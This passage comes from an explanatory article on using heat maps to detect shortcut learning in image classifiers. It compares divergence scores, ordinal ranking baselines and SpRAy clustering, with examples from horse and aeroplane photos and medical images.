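### Comparison with a clean network

The strongest evidence for heat maps comes from comparing many networks. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks with each of several artefacts as a shortcut and 100 clean ones. They also trained a classifier to tell from a single integrated-gradients map which kind of network had produced it. On maps from new networks, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time for simple flat shapes and 99 to 100% for three-dimensional ones. It often succeeded even on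 images without the artefact, where people could see no obvious sign of it.

So heat maps do contain information about training. But the clean networks had trained without the artefact, so the classifier may have detected exposure to the artefact rather than reliance on it. This is a real possibility because, in the cat-and-dog comparison of networks trained on balanced watermarks with networks trained on none, training explained 10 to 33% of the variance even though neither group had a shortcut to learn.

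*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses a better baseline, comparing the tested network with one trained on balanced data and another trained to recognise the suspected cue. For each network, the method ranks image regions by their average importance over a whole test set. If the tested network's ranking resembles the cue detector's more than the balanced network's ranking does, this suggests a shortcut. On face photos, chest X-rays and brain scans, the paper's measures varied with how strongly the cue and the label were associated in training.

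The method requires two extra networks, so it is mainly useful for concepts that can't be pasted into an image and that people may not be able to see, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray.

### Clustering maps to find candidates

No direct reply to the 2026 experiment seems to have appeared yet. The best defence of heat maps may be that they can help people find concepts a classifier might depend on, even if they can't confirm the dependence. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method for this called SpRAy. It computes a heat map for every photo of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, groups similar ones, and shows the groups to a person. On horse photos, with the Fisher vector classifier, it found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright photos, and tags in wide ones.

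If heat maps highlight any prominent mark, SpRAy will probably also find groups for marks that the network ignores. It can also miss real shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that SpRAy works poorly on complex features and on cues that nearly always accompany the class. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps did not reliably reveal reliance on a blurred background. So a class without suspicious groups may still depend on a shortcut.

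These errors matter less when the tester treats each group as a candidate for an insertion test. SpRAy's most useful discovery concerned the neural network that had ignored the horse tag. To make the photos square, the researchers had padded them by repeating the pixels at the edges, and for aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips of sky. The heat maps for aeroplanes formed distinct groups, one of which highlighted these strips. Nobody had noticed this when looking through the maps one by one. When the researchers changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.
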